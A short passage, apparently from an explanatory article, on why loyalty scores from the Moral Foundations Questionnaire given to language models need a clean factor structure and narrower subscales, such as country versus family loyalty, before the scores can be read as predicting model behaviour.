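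The identical loyalty totals of Models A and B showed why a questionnaire needs a clean factor structure before its answers can be attributed to one concern. Items in a clean structure can still have other influences, and some overlap is part of the theory behind Schwartz's circle. But a clean structure doesn't identify what causes the answers to vary together, which could just be skill at recognizing questions about loyalty.

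Better items would still make failures easier to interpret. When total loyalty scores on the MFQ don't predict what models do, the models' answers may be uninformative, or their answers about country and family may predict opposite behavior and cancel out. With a scale that measures only loyalty to country or only loyalty to family, researchers could rule out the second explanation.
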